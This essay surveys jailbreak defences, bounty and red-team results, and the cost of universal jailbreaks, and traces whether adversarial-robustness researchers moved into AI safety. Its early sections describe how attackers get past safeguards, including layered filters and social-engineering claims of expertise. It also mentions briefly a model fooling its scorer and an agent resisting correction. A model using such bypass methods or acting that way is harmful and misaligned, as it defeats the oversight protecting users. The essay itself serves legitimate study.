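The public demonstration exposed a weakness that the bounty had missed. The defence held out for five days, and then four participants got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The two tests are only loosely comparable because Anthropic had revised the prototype and the demonstration gave attackers instant feedback on their answers. Still, Anthropic would have overestimated its defence if it had stopped after the bounty.

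The second-generation defence went 1,700 hours without a universal jailbreak, but this is weaker evidence of improvement than it looks. If attackers found universal jailbreaks at a steady rate of one per 3,700 hours, they would have a 63% chance of finding none in that time, even if the defence had not improved. Better evidence comes from one of its components, which reads the question and answer together and cut successful attacks by more than half. Attackers also found only one serious weakness in the whole test.

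*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges FAR.AI and the British and American government testing bodies for attacking versions of the system. FAR.AI, Gleave's organisation, was therefore testing Anthropic's defences by attacking them, as Carlini and others had once tested image defences without an invitation from the designers.

### Threat models and shared tests

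A threat model makes a claim of safety specific enough to test. Robustness researchers had also learned from the small-perturbation rule how easily they can end up studying a convenient threat model instead of the real problem. In the slides for *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini (2022) separated three reasons for the research: general reliability, resistance to the worst possible attack and resistance to practical attacks. A defence may serve one of these aims and do little for the others.

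OpenAI built threat models into training. Each practice scenario for GPT‑Red, its attacking model, specifies what the attacker controls, such as the body of an email, and what counts as success. GPT‑Red trains together with a group of defending models, much as Mądry and colleagues had trained image networks against attacks that changed along with the network. OpenAI then used GPT‑Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol. On the company's hardest test of direct prompt injection, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as OpenAI's best model from four months earlier, with no loss of ordinary abilities. The result supports the approach as a whole but does not show how much of the improvement came from clear threat models and how much from large amounts of computing. OpenAI does not say whether former robustness researchers introduced either.

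The link to particular people is clearer for shared benchmarks, since RobustBench's makers helped build JailbreakBench. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, has now compared the safeguards on commercial models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports how much an attacker using FAR.AI's tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject such as cyberattacks.

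FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. FAR.AI combined known techniques and did not adapt them to each model, so it calls the result a minimum standard, as Croce and Hein did with AutoAttack. A stronger attacker could spend much less than these amounts.

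Shared tests can also make weak defences look strong. According to Nasr and colleagues, defences with almost no reported successful attacks on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks. RobustBench and JailbreakBench reduced this danger by accepting new attacks, but a designer can still test a defence against only the old ones.

### Publishing flaws

Nasr and colleagues admitted that other people could misuse their attacks. They published because they thought it more dangerous to let companies rely on defences that did not work. Carlini held much the same view when he left Google DeepMind.

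Some evidence suggests that reporting flaws leads to repairs. OpenAI and Google made fixes after FAR.AI shared its findings about their models, according to *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*. This is FAR.AI's own account, and it concerns reports to developers, who can act on a flaw before attackers learn of it, so it is weaker evidence for publishing every detail.

A report of a flaw can also have consequences out of proportion to the flaw itself. In June 2026 Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. The US government learned of their report and imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for all users. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic (2026) said that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than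 99% of the time but also interrupts more harmless programming work. Willison (2026) wrote during the suspension that Carlini was reportedly one of three Anthropic employees sent to meet the Commerce Department.

People disagreed about what counted as a jailbreak. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) treats the model's restriction as broken, while SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that the company answered an earlier claim by saying it was not a real jailbreak. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale from 0 to 4. A jailbreak scores higher if it gives attackers abilities they could not get elsewhere, works on many tasks, takes little effort to use and is easy to find. The scale partly answers the position paper's complaint that nobody had defined success, though a company that helps write the scale has an interest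 in how its own failures score.

### What any security researcher would have brought

Most of these habits are older than adversarial examples. Security researchers have long assumed that an attacker knows how a system works, a principle that Nasr and colleagues trace to 1883. They also write threat models, hire outsiders to break into systems, report flaws and score their severity. Nasr and colleagues concluded that testing a language model's defences is more like computer security than earlier research on adversarial examples.

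Robustness research added a smaller set of technical skills. Specialists can recognise a gradient that misleads the attacker, as in SABRE, train a model against attacks that keep changing, and choose what an attack should optimise. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The Adversarial Mind*, Carlini said that the simplest objective is usually best because it is easy to debug. Specialists had also seen attackers fool a classifier and its detector at the same time, which gave them good reason to doubt that a filter would make a chatbot safe.

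Some current attacks need little of this expertise. Gleave was surprised that many of the most effective jailbreaks resemble "social engineering a rather credulous individual", for example by claiming to be a licensed expert. A good security researcher might have guessed this, but would still have had to learn how often machine-learning defences pass their designers' tests and then fail. Carlini and Tramèr knew this from breaking dozens of them.

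### When raising the attacker's costs is enough

Worst-case thinking has the weakness of ignoring how much a successful attack costs. If each attempt costs c dollars and works with probability p, an attacker can expect to spend c/p dollars to succeed. At $1 an attempt, lowering p from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10,000 raises the expected cost from $10 to $10,000. Both systems would fail a test that checks only whether any attack exists, although the one with the lower p would deter many more people.

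Gleave now gives much more weight to the difficulties attackers face. He had worked on robustness for a decade and spent much of that time arguing that attackers had the advantage. In a 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant*, he said that for detailed help with harmful requests "it seems like it's defense dominant with the right technologies". Someone who alters a picture has to change only one label, while someone seeking help with a weapon has to keep the model cooperating over thousands of words and evade filters, monitoring of the model's reasoning and later checks of the account.

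By his estimate, an expert needs weeks to find a universal jailbreak for the best-defended models, and the developer can then retrain its filters quickly. Davies also said in *State of Jailbreaks* that his team at the British institute needed about ten minutes to break one model and over seven hours to break another released six months later. He attributed the increase more to the companies' investment in safeguards than to any increase in the models' intelligence. His team had still broken every model it tested, and he thought a full solution was a long way off.

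Layers of defense help less if they fail on the same requests. If three filters each miss one harmful exchange in ten, and their mistakes are independent, only one in a thousand gets past all three. An adaptive attacker looks for the requests that all three miss. Nasr and colleagues got past combinations of filters, and Gleave worries that a detector that uses little compute and reads the model's internal signals may miss the same things the model does. Anthropic found that its internal detector and its separate classifier caught different things, which suggests their mistakes were at least partly independent.

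Developers also need layers that add little to computing costs and rarely block harmless requests. Anthropic's first classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7%, while the second generation raised them by about 1% and refused only 0.05% of harmless requests in a month of use. Fable 5 was stricter, and Gleave complained that a question about fermenting sake had switched him to a less capable model. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that an update had reduced such switches in biology by about 85%.

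Rando and colleagues had accepted in 2025 that layered safeguards protect users, but they objected that a complicated, secret system is hard for outsiders to test, so people may mistake obscurity for strength. The tests by FAR.AI and the government institutes partly address this objection, although the public still has to trust their reports. On balance, the evidence since 2025 favours Gleave on ordinary misuse of well-defended models. It does not extend to models whose weights anyone can download, which FAR.AI has always been able to break within a few hours.

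Gleave's change of mind is consistent with Carlini's advice, because requiring an attacker to fool several systems for a long time without losing an account is a different problem from making one classifier perfect. But the argument from cost assumes an attacker with a limited budget. FAR.AI's 2023 analysis also considered a model that learns, over long training, to fool the system that scores it. Making each attempt more expensive offers little protection in that case, because the developer pays for the attempts.

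## How many robustness researchers moved

No one seems to have directly counted how many adversarial robustness researchers moved into AI safety. The well-documented careers belong to a few dozen people, while the field has produced thousands of papers, so most of its members plausibly did something else. Two rough ways to check are to follow the researchers behind a fixed list of papers and to compare how much researchers publish on the two subjects.

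### The authors of seven landmark papers

The list starts with the 2013 paper that named adversarial examples and the 2014 paper that explained them with arithmetic. Next are the 2017 paper on adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues and the 2018 attack on nine defences by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner. The last three papers, on certified defences, are by Wong and Kolter; Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang; and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter. The seven papers have 23 different authors, with Szegedy, Goodfellow and Kolter each co-writing two.

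| Main work or post in 2026 | Researchers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Kolter, Zaremba | 2 |
| Security | Carlini | 1 |
| General AI development | Erhan | 1 |
| Academic machine learning | None confirmed | 0 |
| Other | Mądry | 1 |
| Unconfirmed, latest record from 2024 or 2025 | Goodfellow, Makelov, Steinhardt, Sutskever, Szegedy, Tsipras, Wong | 7 |
| Unconfirmed, recent work not checked | Athalye, Bruna, Cohen, Fergus, Liang, Raghunathan, Rosenfeld, Schmidt, Shlens, Vladu, Wagner | 11 |
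| Total | | 23 |

Nobody has looked up the last eleven people, so "unconfirmed" does not mean that a search found nothing. Their home pages would probably settle most cases. The zero for academic machine learning is almost certainly too low, since Liang and Wagner, for example, were at Stanford and Berkeley when they wrote their landmark papers. The five confirmed people are among the most prominent of the 23, so two out of five is not an estimate of how many moved.

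Some of the confirmed cases could go in another row. Kolter counts as safety because of his role on OpenAI's board, but he is also a professor and would count as an academic if the table sorted people by main employer. Carlini works at Anthropic and calls himself a computer security person. His 2025 papers, according to ML Anthology's *Carlini, Nicholas*, include a benchmark that tests whether AI can break defences against adversarial examples on its own. He would move up a row if all protection against misuse counted as safety.

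Mądry's career shows why a count from a single year can mislead. He led safety work at OpenAI from 2023 to 2024 and left the company in May 2026 for a venture on the economics of AI. A table for early 2024 would have listed both him and Sutskever, who was co-leading OpenAI's superalignment team at the time, under safety.

Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the most recent move. In March 2026 he became Head of AI Resilience at the company's non-profit foundation, and Business Today (2026) quoted Sam Altman as saying that he had many ideas for "a new kind of AI safety". Zaremba names four areas of work in *Resilience in the age of AI*: engineered pandemics, cyberattacks on critical systems, human control of AI models, and the effects of AI on young people. His programme was then finalising more than $130 million in grants. For model safety, the OpenAI Foundation plans to support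 independent testing, industry standards and basic research. Most of this work fits the definition of AI safety, although Zaremba's job is to fund it rather than do the experiments.

Adversarial examples probably did not lead him there. His essay does not mention the 2013 paper or its subject. He wrote that OpenAI's early team had thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment, and that he now considers alignment only one part of the problem. For the rest, he takes building codes and electrical standards as models. He was using a memoir about smallpox eradication as a guidebook, according to Heath (2026) in *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*.

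Other co-authors on that paper went into other fields. AI Engineer's conference speaker page for Dumitru Erhan describes him as a senior research director at Google DeepMind and co-lead of Gemini Omni, with research on visual understanding and generated media. In October 2025 Goodfellow described himself as a research scientist at DeepMind and wrote about his team's work on AI for fusion energy.

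Szegedy is harder to classify. In September 2025 Szegedy was chief scientist at Morph Labs and worked on autoformalization, in which AI translates ordinary mathematics into a form that a computer can check. TWIML AI's *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy* (2025) presents this as a route to safer AI, because a checked proof can't contain the mistakes that language models make in loose reasoning. But the daily work is mostly mathematics. Scientific American reported that a system from Math, Inc., a company in the same field, turned a proof about packing spheres in 24 dimensions into about 120,000 lines of checkable code. This work seems better described as general AI development unless the results are used mainly for safety.

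The evidence for the other five people in the "latest record" row dates from 2024. Sutskever left OpenAI that year and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which says it aims to build superintelligent AI safely, so his classification depends on how far one accepts that description. Steinhardt was at Transluce, and Makelov was publishing on interpretability. The evidence is a system card for Tsipras and a jailbreak benchmark for Wong, which is too little to show what either mainly does.

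On a generous reading, six of the 23 people work in safety (Kolter, Zaremba, Carlini, Sutskever, Steinhardt and Makelov). A majority would be twelve, so if Szegedy and Goodfellow are still doing what they did in 2025, six of the thirteen remaining people would also have to work in safety. That looks unlikely, but the records don't rule it out.

Even a complete table would not represent all robustness researchers, because companies and funders seek out people who wrote famous papers. OpenAI, for example, gave Kolter's research as its reason for appointing him. Someone who wrote two little-known papers on certified defences as a student and then took a programming job gets fewer such offers and is harder to trace. The share working in safety is therefore probably higher among these 23 people than among robustness researchers as a whole.

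### The size of the robustness literature

In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini put the number of papers on adversarial examples at almost 10,000. He also kept a public list of them. According to Waseda University's *New pages*, it had 13,697 entries when the updates stopped in September 2025. Carlini's reading guide (2018), last updated in November 2019, linked to more than 1,000 papers.

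A research group at Waseda University in Japan has continued Carlini's list with a classifier. The classifier was trained on his entries to recognize words that mark a paper on the subject, and it scores each new paper. In a test on papers held back from training, it ranked a listed paper above an unlisted one 99.8% of the time. The group's continuation has 2,806 papers from 15 September 2025 to 1 September 2026, which brings the combined total to about 16,500.

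That is roughly 240 new papers a month, compared with at most 180 a month between November 2019 and September 2025. The continuation includes every paper with a score of at least 40%, so some probably don't belong and the real increase may be smaller. But there is no sign that the field is shrinking as researchers leave for AI safety.

Not all adversarial robustness research is now about chatbots. The entries for August 2026 include many papers on jailbreaks and prompt injection, but also papers on clothing that hides its wearer from person detectors, malware that evades detection, and more reliable recognition of traffic signs. The exact mixture means little, because a classifier trained on the old list will tend to favour papers that resemble old ones, but much of the earlier research is clearly still going on.

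### Safety papers at the main conferences

For comparison, an automated classification made in 2026 put 2,328 papers under AI safety, out of all 55,794 accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine-learning conferences.

| Conference year | Papers on AI safety | Safety's share | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 3,669 |
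| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 12,249 |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 8.3% | 11,979 |

A language model sorted the papers into four classes based on their titles and abstracts: AI safety, meaning risks from the most advanced models and from misaligned ones; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. It then assigned each safety paper one of 17 subjects.

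The adversarial robustness category has 298 papers, fewer than interpretability with 657 and alignment training with 457. Red-teaming has 286 and safeguards 199. A jailbreak paper could reasonably go under robustness, red-teaming or safeguards, so the robustness count alone understates the amount of safety research closest to adversarial examples. Together the three categories have 783 papers, about a third of the total.

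Robustness was the largest safety subject from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. But all the safety subjects together had only 105 papers from 2020 to 2022, while Carlini's list grew by thousands. The classifier must have left most robustness papers out of safety, probably because an abstract about misread photographs fits better under reliability. These counts therefore don't show that robustness researchers made up much of the safety field before chatbots arrived.

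The later growth does not show that researchers moved either. If a group that studied altered images in 2021 writes one jailbreak paper and four more image papers in 2025, the safety count rises by one although nobody has changed fields. A few prolific authors can also account for a noticeable share of the papers on a subject. For example, ML Anthology lists 47 papers by Carlini.

Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had an author or funder from a list of safety organisations. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers available in full did, or 16%. The check misses perhaps a tenth of affiliations, too few to explain the fall. Most of the growth in safety papers therefore comes from people outside these organisations, and some of them may be robustness researchers who would not say they had moved into safety.

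### A map of citations

In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) used a map of science made by CSET, the Georgetown research centre, which groups papers into clusters based on the citations between them. They found 42 candidate clusters with a keyword search and narrowed these to 13 by reading titles. They then checked random samples of abstracts and kept eight clusters, containing 15,197 papers.

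Three of the eight clusters concerned robustness. The largest had 4,406 papers, almost all on adversarial examples. Another had 967 on a mixture of attacks, and the third had 781, mostly on testing and verifying machine-learning systems. After allowing for irrelevant papers, the three clusters held about 5,600 papers on robustness by 2021. Almost none were published before 2014, and the number rose steeply from about 2017. Researchers in the United States and China rapidly increased their output between 2018 and 2020, so a sample of authors from seven mostly American papers misses a large part of the field.

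Toner and Acharya counted robustness research as AI safety, and their figure is more than fifty times the 105 safety papers that the 2026 classification found for 2020 to 2022. Part of the gap exists because the map covers far more than three conferences, but much of it must come from the definition of safety. ETO, CSET's technology observatory, notes that AI safety research has no authoritative definition, so it had to write its own for its count.

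They also found a cluster of 1,268 papers on AI risk and the future of AI, separate from the research on adversarial examples. Its second most cited work was the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Because citations determine the clusters, the separation suggests that robustness researchers mostly cited one another and seldom cited the literature on AI risk. This evidence is indirect, but it fits the view that most of them worked apart from the people who called their subject AI safety.

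### Movers in the safety literature

*What holds AI safety together?*, by two social science doctoral students, studies co-authorship among people who write AI safety papers. They collected 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025, with 1,815 authors at 363 institutions, and linked any two people who had written a paper together. They then measured how often each person lies on the shortest path between two others. This measure is high for someone who connects groups that would otherwise have little contact.

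Fewer than 10% of the authors had more than one affiliation across the papers, but they made up more than 60% of the best-connected quarter. Most of them were "mid-career movers" rather than students who had gone to a company or non-profit after their first papers. The study records changes of institution, often between a university and a company, rather than changes of research topic. It would count Carlini as a mover for going from Google to Anthropic with the same research, but not a professor who dropped image classifiers for alignment at the same university.

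The method may also explain some of the result. An author generally needs at least two papers in the collection to show two affiliations across papers, and a second paper usually adds co-authors, which makes the author more central. Readers objected that 200 hand-picked papers were too few, and one pointed out that the training programme MATS alone had contributed to about 185. The students agreed that they should compare their results with those from a larger, less selective collection.

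### What a study of careers would need

These figures make it likely that most robustness researchers did not move, but they are not enough to calculate a percentage. A proper study would start with a list of people, such as everyone who wrote at least two robustness papers between 2014 and 2020. Carlini's list could supply the names, though someone would have to separate different authors who share a name. The researchers would then draw a random sample and follow every person in it, including those who stopped publishing. Leaving them out would make moving look more common than it was, because students who left research would not be counted in the total.

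The sample need not be enormous. If a share p of the field moved and the study follows n people, the usual margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If the true share is 5%, the margin of error with a sample of 400 people is about two percentage points. With 23 people, it would be about nine points, even if the sample were random.

The study would also need to define safety in advance, with a strict and a broad version, and report results under both. Two people should classify each career independently. The study should record each person's topic and employer for every year, to identify people like Mądry who entered safety and later left. It should also note whether an interest in safety came before the robustness work, as it did for Hendrycks and Steinhardt.

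An estimate of how many robustness researchers moved would also need a comparison group. Safety's share of conference papers rose from 0.3% to 8.3% between 2019 and 2026, which means many machine-learning researchers with no background in robustness must have taken up the subject. Suppose 8% of robustness researchers moved into safety, and 6% of similar researchers who had worked on, say, image generation did the same. A background in robustness would then account for at most two of the eight percentage points.

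## Why most did not move

Nobody seems to have surveyed robustness researchers about why they stayed out of AI safety. The evidence comes from what some of them wrote about their aims, surveys and interviews of machine-learning researchers in general, and inferences from careers. People who change jobs explain themselves more often than people who stay, so the movers' reasons are better documented.

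Having an aim other than safety was not enough to keep researchers from moving. Carlini came from computer security and Mądry wanted reliable models, yet both took posts close to release decisions. Staying in a field also needs less explanation than leaving it, and several weak reasons could together have kept researchers where they were without their consciously deciding to stay.

The table ranks six explanations from the best supported to the worst.

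| Explanation | What it mainly rests on | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| They had different aims | Researchers' own statements | Fairly strong |
| "AI safety" already covered their work | Published definitions; inference about individuals | Strong for the definitions, weak for what individuals thought |
| They doubted catastrophic risk or gave it low priority | Statements by machine-learning researchers in general | Moderate for low priority, weak for dislike of the subject |
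| They had other places to go | Career records; inference about reasons | Good that such jobs existed, weak on how many people chose them |
| Universities rewarded other work | Mostly inference | Weak |
| Safety researchers gave them a cool reception | Safety researchers' statements; inference about the effect | Weakest |

### Different aims

Many robustness researchers stated their aims, which seldom included preventing a catastrophe. In the defence papers that Gilmer and colleagues criticised in 2018, the stated motivation was security. Goodfellow also valued small perturbations as a subject for basic research, and Mądry spoke of making models reliable enough to use.

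Researchers can study the conflict between accuracy and robustness for different reasons. FAR.AI's 2023 essay, *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems*, cites a proof by Tsipras and others that the two conflict in a simplified setting. It also notes that DensePure, a leading certified defence of 2022, classified 84% of unaltered ImageNet pictures correctly, a level ordinary networks had reached four years earlier. FAR.AI took such results as a sign that the most capable AI systems at any time may be particularly vulnerable. A theorist could be just as interested in what the results show about how networks learn, and draw no conclusion about AI risk.

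Others thought robustness was part of building AI properly. *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind's plan to make AI systems robust & reliable* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019) presents Kohli's view that robustness is a core issue in AI design. Someone who believes that has no obvious reason to leave mainstream machine learning for a separate safety field.

People could also leave robustness without going into safety. Yash Sharma had built up expertise in robustness but switched focus in graduate school. On the AI company Imbue's podcast (2021), he explained the switch as a choice between exploring something new and continuing to exploit what he already knew.

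The main weakness of this evidence is that people write papers for reviewers. Anyone judging Hendrycks by his 2019 benchmark paper alone, for example, would have put him among the researchers with other aims. Some who stayed may also have cared about AI risk without writing about it. But in Toner and Acharya's citation map, robustness papers mostly cited one another, which suggests that such people were a minority.

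### A wider meaning of "AI safety"

Some researchers may never have needed to move because other people already counted their work as safety. Whether it counted depends partly on how "AI safety" is defined. Toner and Acharya counted robustness as safety research. They list many competing labels, including trustworthy, responsible, beneficial and friendly AI, and write that "AI safety" had come to mean mainly technical research.

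Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, give the most detailed evidence that robustness belongs under the AI safety label. They searched two large databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". The search returned 2,666 papers, and they found 117 more by following citations from 11 influential ones. They kept 383 after removing papers that were not mainly about AI, that applied only to one narrow use, or whose stated motivation did not include a need for safe AI.

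Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted these papers into eight kinds of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, the subject of Hendrycks's early benchmarks. Adversarial attacks ranked sixth, ahead of changing data and undesirable behaviour such as an agent resisting correction. When they mapped which terms occurred together in the abstracts, attacks and defences formed one of four clusters. One of their highly cited examples treats adversarial robustness as robust optimisation, a description that fits the 2017 paper by Mądry and colleagues. On this account, that paper was safety research, published six years before Mądry took a safety post.

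The review is a poor guide to robustness's share of safety research. A search for "robust" was bound to find robustness papers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that the databases also leave out most preprints and all forum posts, where much of the writing on AI risk appears. But they required papers to have a safety motive, so the result does show that a fair number of people studying attacks gave safety as a reason.

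It is less clear that the term "AI safety" has widened. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue that safety engineering has a long and broad history, and that recent discussion has narrowed "AI safety" to existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or future. The 2016 agenda by Amodei and colleagues already included distribution shift and adversarial examples, so robustness researchers may have been able to use the label from early on, whether or not they did.

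The term "AI safety" has stayed broad in official use. The steering committee for the Singapore AI Safety Institute's 2026 list of research priorities included Dawn Song, who came from computer security, as well as Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, who are known for warning about advanced AI. Song could help set priorities for safety research while continuing to study attackers.

The boundary still excludes some people. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected safety papers using keywords that included "AI robustness", "distributional shift" and "jailbreaking", then instructed a language model to reject papers on traditional cybersecurity threats. A paper on misclassified photographs might be kept while one on malware that evades a detector is rejected, even if both use the same method of attack.

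Judged by their main work, someone who improved image classifiers in 2018 and still does so has not moved into safety. A broader definition of safety that includes adversarial robustness can remove the question of why most researchers did not move, since they were already in the field, but it gives little information about what they did next. There is also little evidence that these researchers thought of themselves as safety researchers. Among those on record, Kohli comes closest to having done so.

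### Doubt about catastrophic risk, or other priorities

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also argue that tying safety to existential risk may exclude people who care about safety but approach it differently, and may create resistance among those who reject predictions of such a risk. Their review did not test this argument, since it counted papers and did not ask researchers why they had joined or avoided the field.

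In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, a later article for a general audience, Kasirzadeh (2025) reports that only a very small fraction of the 383 papers dealt explicitly with extinction, and about two thirds proposed or tested practical remedies. She thinks a narrow focus on extinction sidelines the engineers who are already fixing today's fragile systems.

Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that today's fixes will not work on superintelligent systems. She replies that safety engineering has always advanced in small steps, as when early aircraft inspections developed into modern airworthiness rules. The second is that talk of extinction attracts attention and money to important problems. She accepts that focus has value but thinks it does harm once it crowds out other research or reduces public trust. Her first reply is weaker, because aircraft inspectors could learn from each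 crash, while people worried about extinction fear a failure that leaves no chance to learn.

Surveys show little sign that machine-learning researchers are generally hostile to AI safety. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), 68% of respondents wanted the field to prioritize AI safety more, compared with 47% in a similar survey in 2016. Only 3% had never heard of it, though just 15% called themselves very familiar with it.

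A larger survey suggests why this goodwill did not lead more people to change fields. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) summarised Russell's argument that an advanced AI system would give people exactly what they asked for instead of what they wanted. Among respondents, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally consider it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

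Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found a similar mixture of views among 111 AI experts. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. These figures add up to 120%, so at least 20% agreed with both statements if everyone answered both questions. 42% thought artificial general intelligence was too far away to be worth worrying about. On a five-point scale of agreement that the risks are overstated, academics averaged 3.27 and safety researchers 1.57.

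Many of Field's respondents did not know the standard arguments. About 63% knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. For the alignment problem, the figure was a third. The least concerned respondents were the least familiar with these concepts. Field concludes that safety researchers should begin by explaining their ideas better, but it may also be that people who don't think a danger is real don't read about it.

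About 10% of the 1,090 people Field contacted replied, and those with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply. None of these surveys reports separate figures for robustness researchers. They all predate 2026, and AI has improved so quickly that views about distant risks may have changed.

In early 2022 Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about risks from advanced AI and asked some of them whether they would work on alignment. Of the 55 who answered, 13 were potentially interested. Others said they had different priorities or skills, would need to see examples of the problem in existing systems, or were not at the forefront of the relevant research.

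In *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, Gates (2022) concluded that researchers wanted specific projects close to their existing work rather than a complete change of direction. That preference should have made the move easier for robustness researchers than for most, since several alignment problems closely resemble theirs. Yet Gates found less interest in alignment among researchers in computer vision and optimisation, the two subfields closest to work on adversarial images. This is the most direct evidence available, but Gates called the subfield data chaotic and advised against trusting them.

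People's answers also predicted their behaviour poorly. Months later, 15% of the researchers told Gates that the interview had led them to do something new at work. None of them had said during the interview that they would be interested in alignment research. Opinion surveys may be no better at predicting who changes field.

The evidence that researchers who did not move saw safety as a low priority is much stronger than the evidence that they actively disliked it. Talk of extinction surely put some of them off, but the surveys are consistent with a larger group who thought safety was worthwhile and prioritized other work.

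### Other places to go

Robustness researchers had skills that other employers wanted. Blaine Nelson studied adversarial machine learning at Berkeley, finished a doctorate there in 2010 and later became principal machine-learning engineer at Robust Intelligence, which sells protection for AI systems. The company's profile, *Blaine Nelson* (2021), presents the job as a way to use that research to improve the company's product. Gray Swan AI now offers similar work, some of which would count as safety under a broad definition.

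Others went into general AI development. Salman works on OpenAI's language models, and Goodfellow went on to apply AI to fusion energy. According to Scale AI's undated event page *Christian Szegedy*, Szegedy discovered adversarial examples, turned to formal reasoning while still at Google, and dreams of automating software work. His case suggests that some people found another problem more exciting.

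Defence agencies gave researchers a reason to stay with robustness. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme, and the Swiss defence procurement agency's research arm helped fund Debenedetti. Armies have real adversaries, so a researcher with this kind of funding could work on attacks and defences without taking a view on catastrophic risk.

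These examples show that researchers had alternatives to safety work, but not how common each one was or whether anyone turned down a safety job for another one. Demand for the same skills also led toward safety, as when OpenAI appointed Kolter to its board.

### What universities rewarded

Small-image benchmarks suited academic careers because a student with a slightly better defence had a clear result to publish. Alignment had no comparable benchmark in 2018, and companies soon owned the most advanced language models.

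*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires* (2025) attributes the field's slow progress largely to a narrow focus on improving benchmark scores and too little rigorous testing. It also notes that language models are often proprietary and that outsiders can't see inside them. Both points fit the idea that rewards kept people working on images, but the paper discusses why the research stalled, not why individuals chose their subjects. Some of Gates's interviewees said they were not at the forefront, which is closer to a personal reason, though they could have meant their knowledge as much as their access.

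There are also good reasons to doubt that a lack of money and access kept most researchers from moving. Competing on the image leaderboard became expensive too, as the record model of Bartoldson and colleagues showed. University researchers built JailbreakBench partly around models that anyone can download. Without access, researchers could not do some safety work, such as studying a model before its release, but university groups could still do plenty.

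Academic rewards should also have changed after 2022, when chatbots became famous and conferences began to accept far more safety papers. Many researchers did switch to language models, but others kept working on altered images, malware and traffic signs, even though a closely related subject had become fashionable. Rewards therefore explain why people stayed before chatbots became famous better than why they stayed afterwards. They could also explain why some of those who did move waited until 2023.

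### A cool reception

Safety researchers were not always eager for help with robustness. According to *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems*, the safety community had often assumed that AI would become robust as it became more capable and general, which would have left little reason to recruit specialists. The essay disputes this assumption, partly because of the successful attacks on KataGo.

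FAR.AI would consider robustness solved if nobody could in practice exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. This is a low bar, since attackers could still exploit the systems in smaller ways. FAR.AI then estimated when robustness would be solved relative to the arrival of "transformative" AI, meaning AI that profoundly changes society.

| When robustness is solved | FAR.AI's estimate in 2023 |
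|---|---|
| Before transformative AI | 20% |
| After transformative AI | 45% |
| Never | 35% |

The 45% partly reflects an expectation that funding would grow greatly once much of the economy depended on vulnerable systems, and that AI would make the research cheaper. The essay compares this with cryptography, where codebreakers won for decades before defenders pulled ahead. The Data Encryption Standard of 1975 was broken in 1999, largely because its keys were too short, while its 2001 successor was still considered secure. The estimates are subjective, but they imply only a one in five chance that a solution would arrive in time.

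Even so, FAR.AI did not conclude that safety needed many more people working on adversarial robustness in the usual way, noting that the field already had plenty of researchers and had made only modest progress. It was more enthusiastic about alignment methods that still work when some of their parts are vulnerable, which few people were studying. It also called image classification a poor stand-in for transformative AI and wanted more research on very capable systems facing realistic attackers. A specialist in small perturbations could reasonably read this as a request to work on something else.

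Debates on the online forums used by safety researchers were sometimes blunter. One participant recalled conference rooms full of posters on small perturbations, nearly all of which claimed, wrongly in this person's view, to help AI safety. The same critic thought adversarial training mainly made models more capable, and worried that it would remove the visible mistakes and leave only the invisible ones. The claim about capability is hard to reconcile with the image results, where adversarial training made models less accurate on ordinary pictures. The worry about invisible mistakes is more convincing, because models often learned to resist only the attack used in training.

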